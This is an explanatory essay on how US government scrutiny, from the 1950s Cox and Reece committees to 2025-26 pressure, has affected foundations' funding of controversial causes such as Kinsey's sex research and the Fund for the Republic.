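# Government scrutiny of foundations and its effect on controversial grantmaking

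## Why governments can put pressure on foundations

A private foundation is a charity that gets most of its money from one person, family or company, and usually spends it on grants to other organisations. Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie are well-known American examples. American foundations held about $1.2 trillion in 2021 and gave away $110 billion in 2024, or 19% of all charitable giving in the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026).

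Some of that money goes to causes that politicians dislike. Since 1952 members of Congress, and more recently the White House, have repeatedly investigated foundations, taxed them or threatened their tax status over what they fund: alleged subversion in the 1950s, voter registration in the 1960s, and racial justice, immigration and climate work in 2025 and 2026. Funders of AI safety, meaning research and policy work intended to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, have recently met political hostility too. The pressure is much easier to document than its effect on what foundations funded.

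### The kinds of organisation, and what exemption is worth to each

The government's power over foundations comes mostly from tax law. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, divides charities that qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code into two classes. Public charities include churches, hospitals, schools and groups that raise money from many sources. The rest are private foundations. As Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a charity counts as a private foundation unless it shows enough public support or activity to qualify for the lighter rules that apply to public charities.

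One alternative to a foundation is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group, which may lobby without limit and may campaign for candidates as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Its donors generally get no tax deduction, although the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* lists exceptions such as gifts to volunteer fire companies.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor deducts the gift immediately. Under the IRS definition, the sponsor then has legal control of the money and the donor only advises on where it goes, but in practice sponsors nearly always follow the advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 1.8 million of these accounts held $283 billion in 2023.

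Some very rich donors use a private company instead of a foundation or other charity. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did this in 2015, when they pledged 99% of their Facebook shares to a limited liability company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Dana Brakman Reiser, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, finds that this costs donors less in tax than most people would guess. The owners get no deduction when they put money into the company, but they do get one when the company gives it to a charity. They can also lobby, invest in whatever they like, keep the accounts private and take money back out of the company.

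| Form | Donor's deduction | Tax on its own income | Lobbying | Minimum payout | Donors' names public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes; cash gifts up to 30% of income | 1.39% of net investment income | Penalty taxes | 5% of assets a year | Yes, for large donors |
| Public charity | Yes; cash gifts up to 60% of income | Generally none | Limited | None | Generally no |
| 501(c)(4) group | Generally none | Generally none | Unlimited | None | Generally no |
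| Donor-advised fund | Yes, when the donor pays in | Generally none | Not available for political activity | None | Generally no |
| Donor's company | Only when it gives to a charity | Owners pay ordinary income tax | Unlimited | None | No public return |

From 2026, if a donor in the top tax bracket gives a foundation $10 million in cash and has enough income to deduct it, the deduction saves at most 35 cents on the dollar, so the Treasury forgoes nearly $3.5 million. Giving shares that have risen in value can save the donor more, since the donor may be able to deduct their market value without paying tax on the gain. Money left to a foundation at death is exempt from the estate tax, which takes 40% of an estate's value above $15 million. Foundations also pay little tax on their investment income. A foundation that earns $60 million on its investments in a year owes about $830,000, compared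 with $12.6 million at the 21% corporate rate.

Losing tax exemption would hurt some organisations far more than others. An old foundation whose donor died decades ago has few new gifts to lose, and would mainly lose the low tax rate on its investment income. A public charity that relies on yearly donations is much more exposed. Its donors would lose their deductions, and foundations would hesitate to fund it because the tax code penalises them for open-ended grants to groups that are not charities. A 501(c)(4) group has less to lose. A donor's company has no exemption for the IRS to revoke, though it can still receive a subpoena.

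### The two old complaints

Critics have long charged that foundations shelter private wealth from tax. President Truman's Treasury made this charge to Congress in 1950, and *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000), a history, reproduces an example from *Business Week* of the sort of advice that provoked it. The magazine explained that the owner of a family firm could set up a foundation and give it shares each year, until he owned few enough that his heirs could pay the estate tax without selling the business. He would run the foundation during his life and his family would run it afterwards, so the family would keep control of the firm while charity received any dividends on the foundation's shares.

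Foundations' stakes in businesses often paid them no income. In a 1965 report, Treasury officials examined 213 cases in which a foundation owned 20% or more of a business, and almost exactly half had produced no income in the year surveyed. The average yield was about half that of the Dow Jones stocks. This complaint was hard to answer, since the public had given up tax revenue and charity had received little in exchange. Congress dealt with most of the problem in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. People still make a version of the complaint about donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout.

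The other complaint, that foundations use subsidised money to steer public policy, is older and came first from the left. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress in 1912 to charter his foundation, the minister John Haynes Holmes, a cofounder of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, told senators that the foundation "must be repugnant to the whole idea of a democratic society". Rockefeller failed to get the charter from Congress and chartered the foundation in New York State instead. A few years later Frank Walsh, who chaired the federal Commission on Industrial Relations (1916), called large foundations "a menace to the welfare of society". Yoni Appelbaum quotes both remarks in an article reposted by the blog Big Education Ape (2017).

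Foundations can influence policy despite the penalties on lobbying because the law defines lobbying fairly narrowly. Chung notes that the definition may exclude nonpartisan research and discussion of broad social issues that does not mention specific bills. A foundation can therefore lawfully pay for a study that persuades a senator, but not for a letter asking for the senator's vote.

The Treasury Department's 1965 report on private foundations rejected the charge that they had too much power, concluding that they were neither a disproportionate share of the economy nor a dangerous concentration of economic and social power. That conclusion addresses their size better than their influence, since a modest sum can have a large effect in a neglected field.

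### Oversight and independence

Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar of philanthropy, has made one of the strongest cases for oversight. His *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* describes foundations as plutocratic voices with low accountability, generous tax subsidies and a permanent commitment to their donors' preferences. Voters cannot remove a foundation's trustees, and a foundation has no customers to lose. Yet in the $10 million example above, taxpayers in effect put up about a third of the money and had no say in where it went. That contribution gives the public some claim to see the accounts and set conditions.

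Reich argues that foundations can still justify their existence through "discovery", by which he means social experiments that take longer than an elected government will usually wait. *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, a Boston Review contribution to the same debate, adds that freedom from oversight lets foundations protect minority views and address needs that majorities neglect. Treasury officials made much the same defence in their 1965 report, even while proposing new restrictions. They wrote that foundations can move quickly, back untried ventures and "dissent from prevailing attitudes".

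People who argue that tax subsidies justify government pressure on foundations also tend to overlook that churches and universities receive the same deduction. Religious charities received a quarter of all American giving in 2024, yet few people think the deduction entitles a government to choose churches' doctrines or universities' research. Perpetual control by one donor is a better reason for treating foundations differently, and it supports rules about money and disclosure much more readily than rules about which causes foundations may fund.

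In 1965, the Treasury proposed banning deals between foundations and their insiders, requiring a payout and capping business holdings. These rules would apply equally to a foundation that funds ballet and one that funds voter registration. Scrutiny becomes a problem when officials choose which foundations to investigate based on what they support. A foundation that is useful because it can dissent from the government becomes much less useful if officials can punish it for dissenting.

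### The means of pressure

Congressional committees can subpoena a foundation's papers and question its officers in public. Congress can also tax endowments or penalise particular kinds of spending. The IRS can audit an organisation and, after a formal process, revoke its tax exemption. Prosecutors and the criminal branch of the IRS can investigate a foundation or the people who run it. Any official can also denounce a funder by name without needing legal authority.

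Several government actions can harm a foundation well before anyone proves wrongdoing. In *Inside Job*, a paper for a conference of nonprofit lawyers, Mintz (2026) warns foundations that an investigation can mean producing thousands of documents and having executives deposed, even when the chance of losing is low. Mintz is general counsel of the MacArthur Foundation, a large funder with an interest in the matter, but writes in a personal capacity. He ranks criminal investigation among the most severe risks because it could lead to frozen assets and the prosecution of individuals.

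Vague laws make the threats more credible. In 1919 the Treasury held that groups formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational, and the courts never settled on a clear standard for deciding which groups this covered. Congress limited lobbying by charities in 1934 and banned them from election campaigns in 1954. Most public charities still work under the 1934 wording, under which lobbying may be "no substantial part" of what they do. Because this test sets no clear limit, as Chung points out, a charity's lawyer can rarely promise that an audit would end well.

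### The chilling effect, and why it is hard to measure

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear official punishment or the cost of an investigation. The idea comes from First Amendment law. In 1952 Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that a loyalty oath for Oklahoma's state employees would chill the free thought of teachers. The phrase gained its modern legal importance from the Supreme Court's decision in *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), after police in Louisiana had raided a civil rights group and arrested its leaders under laws against subversion. The justices reasoned that a prosecution could deter people from protected speech whatever its chance of success.

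Courts have been wary of people's claims that government scrutiny deterred them from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against plaintiffs who said the Army's surveillance of civilians had chilled their speech, because they could point to no specific harm beyond the chill itself. Historians of philanthropy have a similar difficulty showing that scrutiny changed what foundations funded. They need to look for a retreat, meaning a funder's decision to end, shrink, disguise or never begin a line of grants because it has become politically risky.

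The most common way foundations retreat from controversial grants may well be to drop them before anyone formally proposes them. A programme officer who expects trouble does not write the proposal, or someone at the foundation tells the applicant by phone that this is a bad year to apply. This kind of retreat is hard to detect because a grant that was never made leaves no record.

Funders also have reasons to misreport their fear. A foundation that admits it has retreated shows hostile officials that pressure works and tells grantees that it let them down. Others gain by exaggerating the fear. A sector that wants protection from the courts or Congress will tend to describe the fear as widespread, and a foundation that had tired of a programme can blame pressure from Washington when it ends the programme.

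Some changes that follow government scrutiny might have happened anyway, since foundations change presidents and strategies, and most grants have an end date. In a case Mintz describes, an advocacy group called the American Alliance for Equal Rights asked the IRS to investigate the Gates Foundation and two other funders over scholarships that it said excluded people by race. The request seems to have come to nothing, partly because Gates had already decided to change the terms of the scholarship it funded. Mintz still reports that the episode "cast a chill across some in the field". The complaint therefore did not cause the change at Gates, though it may have caused changes at foundations it did not name. The order of events does not show why Gates made its decision when it did.

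Of the four main kinds of evidence available to researchers, board papers are the best, because trustees and staff wrote them for one another before anyone knew how things would turn out. But outsiders often wait decades to read them, and fear affects what goes into them. Mintz advises foundations to limit "unnecessary but potentially provocative language" in documents that an opponent might obtain in a lawsuit. If foundations follow that advice, their files for 2025 and 2026 will have the largest gaps where trustees and staff were most worried.

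Grant totals are harder to manipulate because foundations must file public returns. But they don't show why money moved, and they lag behind decisions, since a foundation can keep paying a three-year grant long after deciding not to renew it. Broad totals also obscure small cuts. If foundations withdrew $50 million from one contentious field, the loss would be less than 0.05 per cent of what they gave in 2024.

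Researchers can survey funders directly, but the results depend on who answers. In 1952 the House committee investigating foundations wrote to a hundred leaders in education, business, labour, religion and government for their opinions. Joseph Kiger, the committee's director of research, reported in a book for the Russell Sage Foundation (1954) that about a third never replied, and that about two-fifths of the replies were too vague to use or came from people who claimed ignorance. That left roughly 40 useful answers. Few of the people asked were at risk from the subject, whereas funders who fear an investigation have more reason to stay silent.

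Public statements are easy to find and date, but foundations write them with an audience in mind. The 54 large foundations that answered the same committee's questionnaire knew that its members were looking for subversion, so they had good reason to make their grants sound safe. A statement is stronger evidence when it could hurt the speaker, as when a foundation defends an unpopular grantee by name. The case that scrutiny caused a foundation to drop a grant is most persuasive when the papers show that it had planned to renew the grant and changed course after the pressure began, while similar funders that weren't under investigation continued theirs.

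## The Cox and Reece committees, 1952 to 1954

The first big federal inquiry into foundations came from the left. In 1915 the Commission on Industrial Relations, under Frank Walsh, held hearings on the Rockefeller and Carnegie philanthropies. A year earlier, Colorado militiamen had attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, and several of the strikers' wives and children had died. The Rockefellers controlled the largest coal company in the dispute, and Walsh suspected that their new foundation would protect the family's business interests in the name of research. Congress passed no law on foundations as a result. When it returned to the subject in 1952, most of the accusers were conservatives, who feared that the foundations built on the Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford fortunes were funding efforts to undermine capitalism.

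### Cox's resolution

Eugene Cox, a Democratic congressman from Georgia and a segregationist, proposed the investigation in August 1951. His example of subversive grantmaking was a series of civil liberties studies at Cornell University, to which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $167,500 between 1944 and 1952. According to a history of the grant by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Cox wrongly named Walter Gellhorn, a Columbia law professor whom the House Un-American Activities Committee had investigated, as the administrator of the money. Robert Cushman of Cornell ran the series, and Gellhorn was only one of its authors. The studies covered government loyalty programmes and the Un-American Activities Committee itself, so Cox was treating research on the government's search for subversives as subversive.

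The House adopted a later version, House Resolution 561, on 4 April 1952. According to the *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953), the resolution directed the new committee to look for foundations that spent money on "un-American and subversive activities" or on anything else against the country's interest or traditions. People in 1952 had at least a rough idea of what "subversive" meant, but the wording about traditions was so vague that a majority of the committee could apply it to any grant they disliked.

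Some members of Congress warned that Cox might target the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), as well as the Rosenwald, Guggenheim and Rockefeller foundations, according to *Congress Asked for $100,000 to Investigate Tax-Exempt Foundations*, a report from that year by the Jewish news agency JTA. Cox got $75,000 of the $100,000 he wanted.

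### What the Cox committee did and found

The House approved the committee's funding on 2 July, less than six months before the committee's deadline of 1 January 1953. In that time the staff sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations and interviewed more than 200 people. They failed to get the executive order they needed to examine foundations' tax returns, so they could not establish how many foundations there were. Estimates ran from about a thousand to 32,500, depending on how "foundation" was defined.

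The larger foundations took the questionnaire seriously. The Rockefeller Foundation's answers ran to at least 79 pages. The foundation's officials wrote that they would regret having to claim credit for their grantees' achievements "by way of self-justification", in a passage Kiger quotes in his Russell Sage Foundation book.

About 40 people testified in the autumn and winter of 1952. The committee questioned the heads of the major foundations, according to *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals* (The Harvard Crimson, 1955). It also heard from former communists such as Louis Budenz, once an editor of the party's *Daily Worker*, according to the blog post *The U.S. House Investigates Tax-Exempt Foundations, pt. 1* (2022). Cox died on 24 December, before the report was complete. Two days earlier, the committee's counsel, Harold Keele, had read him a draft of the first half,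 which he approved. Brooks Hays, an Arkansas Democrat, completed the committee's work as acting chairman.

The members sorted the complaints into twelve questions. On communism, they concluded that Moscow had decided about twenty years earlier to infiltrate American cultural organizations, including foundations, and had mostly failed. A few small foundations had become "captives of the Communist Party", but otherwise "very few actual Communists or Communist sympathizers obtained positions of influence". The exception was Alger Hiss, a former State Department official who had been president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He went to prison in 1951 for lying about passing documents to a Soviet spy, but the members found no official act of his at the Endowment that had helped the communist cause.

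They were less comfortable about grants. They thought the number that had gone to communists and sympathisers was "alarming" in total but "surprisingly small" as a share of all grants. Their figures came from the Guggenheim Foundation, which awards fellowships to individual scholars and artists. Government agencies had mentioned 40 of its fellows unfavourably, and another 41 had ten or more "citations". Together, these fellows made up about 4% of the more than 2,000 people it had supported. The figures are weak evidence of disloyalty, because a citation in those years might mean only that an investigator had linked someone's name to a suspect organisation.

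The committee concluded that "on balance the record of the foundations is good". It answered the wider charge that foundations had promoted socialism by distinguishing studying a subject from advocating it, and accepted university programmes on Russia on that basis. It called foundations' international work "entirely praiseworthy". It listed race relations, without complaint, among the fields that foundations had advanced, so the predicted attack on the NAACP did not appear in the report.

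This acquittal came with conditions. Foundations had told the committee that they were now more alert to the danger of helping subversives, and the members took that as a reason to be lenient. They wanted "meticulous screening" of the people who ran Russian studies. They also noted that the Guggenheim Foundation was more exposed than funders that supported institutions, since an institution is easier to check than a person. With the threat of further trouble still present, a trustee reading this mostly friendly report in 1953 could reasonably have concluded that the safe course was to fund universities and to look into the politics of anyone who applied alone.

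Foundation leaders had already accepted some restrictions. In September 1952 Chester Barnard, the Rockefeller Foundation's outgoing president, defended academic freedom but called security restrictions in some areas of research an "unavoidable evil", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Rockefeller Foundation Sets Academic Freedom Position*.

The committee mainly recommended disclosure. It drafted a bill that would have made foundations' grants and the names of their recipients public. Foundations would also have had to report anyone who gave them more than $200 in a year, but only to the tax authorities. The committee did not try to answer two of its twelve questions, whether families used foundations to keep control of companies and whether they used them to avoid tax. It passed both to the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Treasury officials later produced stronger evidence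 for these two complaints than for any others.

### Why Reece reopened the matter

All six surviving members signed the report. One of them, Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, added a note under his name. He admitted that he had missed part of the hearings, but he thought the committee had been short of time and suggested that the next Congress might continue the work. He was blunter in his preface to *Foundations* (1958), by René Wormser, who had been general counsel to Reece's own committee. There he wrote that the Cox committee had "virtually abandoned" its task.

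Norman Dodd, research director of Reece's committee, listed eight criticisms of the Cox inquiry in *The Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations* (1954):

- It had too little time and too few facilities.
- It accepted foundations' excuses for grants to communists too readily.
- Trustees and officers did not testify under oath.
- It investigated only a few foundations.
- It did not look into foundations' propaganda.
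- It did not ask foundations why they had failed to support "pro-American" projects.
- It left a great deal of evidence unused.
- It did not investigate the Ford Foundation.

Cox's colleagues had already conceded the points about time and coverage. The Rockefeller Foundation alone had made almost 30,000 grants, more than they could review. They had enough money, since they returned about a third of their budget. The complaint about Ford is at least exaggerated, because the members had discussed Ford's overseas programme and reported its officials' defence of it. The complaint about "pro-American" projects is the most revealing, because it rests on the assumption that a foundation owes Congress an explanation for grants it chose not to make.

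Republicans won control of the House in the 1952 elections, and in July 1953 Reece got a committee of his own. When asking for it, he declared that there was evidence of "a diabolical conspiracy back of all this", which Time quoted when the inquiry was over. The House told him to look for political activity, propaganda and attempts to influence legislation, as well as subversion. The committee had three Republicans and two Democrats, Gracie Pfost of Idaho and Wayne Hays of Ohio (not to be confused with Brooks Hays). In February 1954 Reece asked for more funds through *H. Res. 433* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1954).

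### Dodd's argument

Dodd presented his staff report on 10 May 1954, the first day of hearings. He defined an action as subversive if it aimed to change the principles or form of American government by unconstitutional means, but his case went well beyond that definition. He argued that between 1933 and 1936 responsibility for the country's economic welfare had moved heavily to the federal executive, a change so drastic that he called it a "revolution". It had happened peacefully and with the consent of an overwhelming majority of voters, but Dodd thought they would never have agreed unless education had prepared them for it. Since foundations had paid for much of the relevant work in education, he sent his staff to look for "a purposeful relationship" between foundations, educators and the government, and they reported one going back to the start of the century.

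Dodd described this method as "reasoning from total effect to primary and secondary causes". Its weakest step is tracing the New Deal back to the schools. Dean Rusk, who had succeeded Barnard at the Rockefeller Foundation, replied that Dodd had ignored the Great Depression and two world wars, according to Time's *We Pay Our Way* (1954). Mass unemployment is a much simpler explanation of why people voted for Roosevelt. Even if foundations had shaped public opinion as Dodd supposed, that would not have been subversion by his own definition, because a change that voters approve at elections is not unconstitutional.

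He hedged his conclusions, writing that "in no sense should they be considered proved". He also praised foundations' public benefits in his foreword and acknowledged their cooperation. A private publisher then sold the report at five copies for a dollar, with an appeal to readers to demand a permanent committee.

Dodd made a stronger case about the organisations between foundations and universities, such as the Social Science Research Council and the American Council of Learned Societies. Large foundations gave these bodies money and often relied on them to choose who received it. Dodd thought the resulting "interlock" had given the country something close to a national system of education, run by people the public hardly knew. That overstates it, but a few funders and councils did have great influence over social science, and Cox's colleagues had also noticed that some trustees sat on more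 than one board. This is a decent argument for having more funders, though poor evidence of a plot.

### From communists to social science

The case against foundations now had little to do with communism. Much of Dodd's complaint was about empirical social science, research based on surveys, statistics and observed behaviour. He believed that its practitioners cared too little about principles, that their work would lower moral standards, and that many of them secretly thought they could control human behaviour if they had enough money and authority. He objected to *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in the United States, because it criticised the Constitution. The Carnegie Corporation had spent some $250,000 on the study. One witness at the hearings attacked Alfred Kinsey's research on sex as a threat to American morals.

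Dodd's other main charge was that foundations, chiefly Carnegie and Rockefeller, had used grants to turn American schools towards an international outlook and to discredit older traditions. He singled out Ford for trying to solve problems "on a world scale" with capital of around $500 million. He also criticised a pamphlet connected with Ford's educational work for printing the Declaration of Independence without its list of grievances.

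The Harvard Crimson's *Solid Foundations*, an editorial from that May, remarked on the change of subject. Reece had won his first appropriation by promising to expose communist roots, and his committee was now worrying about modern education. One likely reason is that Cox's committee had already looked for communists at the large foundations and found few. A charge about ideas can be made without finding communists. It is also very hard to refute, because a foundation cannot show that its surveys did no harm to the nation's morals, whereas it can sometimes show that a grantee was never a communist.

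On social science, Rusk replied that the relation between empirical studies and general principles is a question "as old as man himself", and that Congress had no jurisdiction over it. On internationalism, he found it "puzzling" to have to defend the idea that educated Americans should know something about the world. He pointed out that the foundation's 35-year campaign against yellow fever had benefited Americans along with everyone else.

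### The end of the hearings and the two reports

Rusk made these points in writing because the hearings stopped before the heads of the large foundations could testify. Time wrote that the foundations had been "denied their day in court". The committee had until the end of the year, but the record of the House Special Committee to Investigate Tax-Exempt Foundations (1954) lists only 19 days of hearings, the last on 9 July. Carnegie and Ford also sent sworn statements. Rowan Gaither, Ford's president, denied that the foundation had used any of its resources for subversion, politics or propaganda.

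Reece blamed his opponents. In his preface to Wormser's book, he complained of "harassments" and wrote that he had expected resistance from liberal newspapers, educators who depended on grants, and men close to the White House. Hays certainly fought him throughout the hearings. His opposition may help explain why Reece wanted to end the hearings, but not why Reece called so many critics before the foundations had a chance to answer.

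The three Republicans released their report in December 1954. It ran to 432 pages, compared with about 15 for Cox's, according to the library record of the House Special Committee to Investigate Tax-Exempt Foundations. The N.Z. Press Association's *Foundations in U.S* reported that they asserted Ford, Carnegie, Rockefeller and other large foundations had "supported subversion". The timing was bad for them because Republicans had just lost the House in the November elections, and the Senate had condemned Joseph McCarthy for his conduct as an investigator of communism less than three weeks before the release.

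Hays and Pfost wrote an angry dissent comparing the majority's conclusions to "the theme of doom in a tragic opera". They had reason to think Reece had made up his mind early, because he had spoken to the House about a conspiracy before his staff had investigated anything.

The Republican majority's recommendations, which Wormser reprinted in his book, were more restrained than its accusations. The majority wanted foundations to close after 10 to 25 years and to make their full tax filings public. It suggested denying tax exemption to any foundation that kept more than 5 or 10% of its capital in one company. If a foundation engaged in subversion or politics, the majority proposed to recover the tax that its donor had originally saved, unless its trustees resigned. Yet it refused to bar foundations from social science, and it accepted that Congress should not control research methods, although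 much of the inquiry had been about them. It asked trustees to consider whether an "overindulgence in empiricism" had harmed society.

### Wormser's defence

Wormser specialised in estate planning, and his book makes the case more carefully than Dodd's report does. He argued that foundation managers had become an elite whom neither shareholders nor voters could check. Reich made a similar argument decades later from a very different political position.

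Wormser also made a good case on tax. The Ford family had put about 90% of the Ford Motor Company's stock into the Ford Foundation, all of it non-voting, which let the family avoid estate tax on most of its fortune and keep control of the company. Wormser also described the Reid Foundation, which held millions of dollars in notes from the publisher of the *New York Herald Tribune*. Reece's majority concluded that this was a business arrangement to help the newspaper and that the foundation should never have had a tax exemption. These cases rest on documents and share counts and are far more persuasive than anything the committee produced about subversion. But like Cox's committee, Reece's left most of the tax questions to the House Ways and Means Committee.

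Conservative writers still use this material. Philanthropy Daily has reprinted Wormser's introduction, and an op-ed that QOSHE carried as *The Reece Committee* (2025) presents the inquiry as a lesson from history. Neither helps much in judging what foundations did in the 1950s.

### How the inquiries differed, and what law followed

The difference between the two committees probably owed more to procedure than to party. Cox, a Democrat, opened with charges nearly as harsh as Reece's, and three Republicans, including Reece, signed his committee's report. Cox's staff began by asking foundations what they had done, and the members then questioned foundation presidents in person. Dodd began with a theory about the New Deal and worked back to the grants. Neither committee had strong evidence of subversion at the large foundations, but Cox's committee said so in its report.

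Congress did not enact Cox's disclosure bill or Reece's main proposals. In 1954 it did ban charities from taking part in election campaigns, but historians usually trace the ban to Senator Lyndon Johnson's quarrel with tax-exempt groups that had opposed him in Texas, rather than to Reece. Johnson added it to a tax bill on 2 July, more than five months before the Reece committee's Republican majority published its report. The majority still thought the law "permits far too much license" and wanted to exclude foundations from political activity altogether. Congress did not limit foundations' business holdings until 1969, after Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat who had also found the Cox inquiry inadequate, had spent years collecting evidence about their finances.

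## Grants dropped and grants defended in the 1950s

Neither committee's main proposals became law, so any effect the inquiries had on grants came through the foundations' own choices. The research most likely to have lost funding because of the inquiries is Alfred Kinsey's work on sex, which the Rockefeller Foundation stopped supporting in 1954, the year of the Reece hearings.

### Rockefeller and Kinsey

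Kinsey was an Indiana University zoologist who studied wasps until the late 1930s, when he agreed to teach a course on marriage and turned to human sexual behaviour. The Rockefeller Foundation funded him through a committee of the National Research Council. His first grant, in 1941, was $1,600. By 1947 he received $40,000 a year, half of what the foundation gave that committee, according to a history by the Rockefeller Archive Center.

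The Rockefeller Foundation had reasons to be nervous long before Congress took an interest. In 1944 Kinsey told Alan Gregg, its director of medical sciences, that police had arrested members of his team. Gregg assured him that nobody at the foundation had thought of repudiating the work, but the foundation did keep quiet about it. In a letter from the Rockefeller Foundation (1947), Gregg explained that it had a long tradition of not calling attention to its grants, and that it invited scientists to leave its name out of their papers. The letter predates Cox's resolution by almost four years, so this discretion is not evidence that Congress drove the foundation to conceal its grants.

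*Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* came out in 1948 and became a bestseller. Some clergy were furious, but one trustee wrote that June that he had not taken the controversy "very seriously". Scientific criticism worried the foundation more. Kinsey's volunteers were disproportionately white and college-educated, and the statisticians the foundation sent to Indiana could not persuade him to use smaller, more representative samples.

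That December Gregg noted that the royalties were far larger than the grant that had supported the book, and he suggested gradually reducing support for the council's sex research. Kinsey replied with thirteen arguments for continuing. The first was that the public would see withdrawal as "a vote of no confidence in the research". In May 1949 the board renewed the money for three years, on condition that Kinsey put his royalties back into the work.

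Kinsey's second volume, on women, appeared in 1953 and caused more outrage than the first. Critics in Congress now used his work against the foundation, and Bryn Mawr College's *The Dodd Report* says Reece's staff specifically targeted his research. The foundation ended its support in 1954. By then Gregg had become a vice-president, and Warren Weaver, who vehemently opposed the grant, oversaw it instead. The Rockefeller Archive Center concludes that the foundation had grown weary of the controversy and thought Kinsey's earnings should allow it to withdraw. Alliance magazine's *Learning from the past to create the present* also stresses the loss of Gregg as an advocate.

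The argument about royalties was probably sincere, since Gregg made it more than two years before Cox proposed an investigation. But it doesn't explain the timing, because the trustees had heard it in 1949 and renewed the grant anyway. Nor was the foundation short of money, as the $40,000 was about a quarter of one per cent of what it appropriated in 1953. By 1954, however, Kinsey had published a more inflammatory book, lost his protector and attracted a hostile House committee. The archive's history quotes no document in which an officer gives Reece as the reason. The most plausible reading is that Congress strengthened the position of people in the foundation who already wanted to end the grant. Weaver disliked it regardless of Reece, but the House committee's attack on the same project would have made it easier for him to win the internal argument.

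Kinsey scrambled for other money and died in 1956 with much of his research unpublished.

### Rockefeller and the Cornell studies

The foundation stood more firmly by the Cornell civil liberties series, which Cox had used as his example of a subversive grant. Its officers had turned down Robert Cushman's first proposal in 1942, nine years before Cox called for an inquiry into foundations, because the topic did not interest them, but they began funding his work in 1944. In 1947 Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, asked the foundation to fund research on the government's loyalty programmes. Joseph Willits, who ran the foundation's social sciences division, persuaded him to let Cushman's team do it, and the trustees approved $110,000 in May 1948.

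By January 1950 the newspaper columnist George Sokolsky was attacking the series, and in particular Walter Gellhorn, whom Cox later singled out too. Gellhorn came to Willits's office to ask whether he was embarrassing the foundation. Willits told him that "only poor work or dishonest work" could do that, according to a memo that the Rockefeller Archive Center found among the foundation's papers on the Reece hearings. Willits wrote the memo in June 1954, while preparing the foundation's defence, so he had some reason to remember his answer as braver than it was.

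His conduct supports what he said, though. The second round of the series produced nine books, including Robert Carr's study of the House Un-American Activities Committee in 1952 and Eleanor Bontecou's study of the federal loyalty programme in 1953, both published after Cox had denounced the project to the House. Gellhorn's *Security, Loyalty, and Science* won an award from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

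Standing by these books was easier than it looks. The trustees had approved about two-thirds of the $167,500 in 1948, three years before Cox spoke, so they were mostly keeping a promise. Starting a similar series in 1954, with Reece's staff going through the files, would have been harder. Willits also ran his division throughout, whereas Gregg no longer ran his. The two grants, made by the same foundation and attacked by the same committees, fared differently partly because only one kept its advocate.

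### What Rockefeller screened for

Cox's committee had called for closer screening of some grantees. Dean Rusk, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, described the limits on its grants in the foundation's *Annual Report 1953*, which he wrote while Reece's report was still pending. The foundation made no grants to "known Communists", he wrote, and had never funded an organisation on the attorney general's list of subversive groups. He justified the policy by citing the government's stated position and communism's attacks on science and scholarship. He did not say when the policy began, so it may predate both inquiries.

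Rusk refused to go further. He thought private bodies should be very wary of writing their own definitions of subversion and should leave investigative techniques to the government. The foundation would rely on a person's reputation for honesty and loyalty. It also would not supervise grantees' conclusions, because that would require an official doctrine in almost every field of knowledge, and no scholar of character would take money on those terms. He warned that it would be "gravely injurious" if fear led to procedures that impaired foundations' work at the frontiers of knowledge.

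This screening was light by the standards of 1954, but it relied on reputation, which a newspaper columnist could damage. Rusk was also writing for an audience that included Reece, so the report is better evidence of the foundation's official position than of what its officers told applicants. He acknowledged that preparing for the Cox hearings took up most of the second half of 1952 and left "little time for reflection" about the foundation's future.

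Iselin's *House Committee Starts Hearing on Foundations* reported that Senator Joseph McCarthy threatened to seek a law revoking foundations' tax exemptions unless universities such as Harvard fired staff who had invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Such a law would have held foundations responsible for the politics of people they had never funded. Harvard also had to send Reece's committee a list of the gifts it had received from foundations.

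### The Fund for the Republic

The Ford Foundation's trustees took a bigger risk than Rockefeller's. In October 1951 they authorised a separate organisation, the Fund for the Republic, to defend freedom of thought and expression against what they saw as growing pressure from the right. They gave it $1 million, then another $14 million in February 1953 on a motion by Henry Ford II. According to Princeton University Library's *Fund for the Republic Records*, they agreed not to manage the Fund or review it each year, and could suspend payment only if the Fund lost its tax exemption or strayed from its purpose. The arrangement protected the Fund if Ford's trustees changed their minds, and it also allowed Ford to disown the Fund's decisions.

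The Fund began timidly. Its planners wanted to avoid a reputation for defending communists, and one of their first projects was a study of the communist menace at home. In its first year, the Fund turned down 46 applications and approved four grants worth $174,500. Fear may have played a part, but Kirkus Reviews, reviewing Thomas Reeves's history of the Fund, attributes the slow start to a lack of full-time leadership.

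Iselin reported that Reece had meanwhile promised to "get" the Fund, which he accused of being out to get investigating committees. Reece's counsel, René Wormser, demanded the "obstetrical and gynecological facts" of its birth. The threat to its tax status came to nothing at first. In January 1954, with the inquiry under way, the Treasury gave the Fund an unqualified exemption. The Fund's president soon left to run for the Senate, and the board replaced him with Robert Hutchins, who was by then at Ford and already a favourite target of the right. He took over on 1 June 1954, in the middle of the hearings, and his appointment suggests that the board was not frightened. Within a year the Fund had committed more than $1.6 million, and Hutchins had proposed studies of blacklisting, teachers' fears and housing for minorities.

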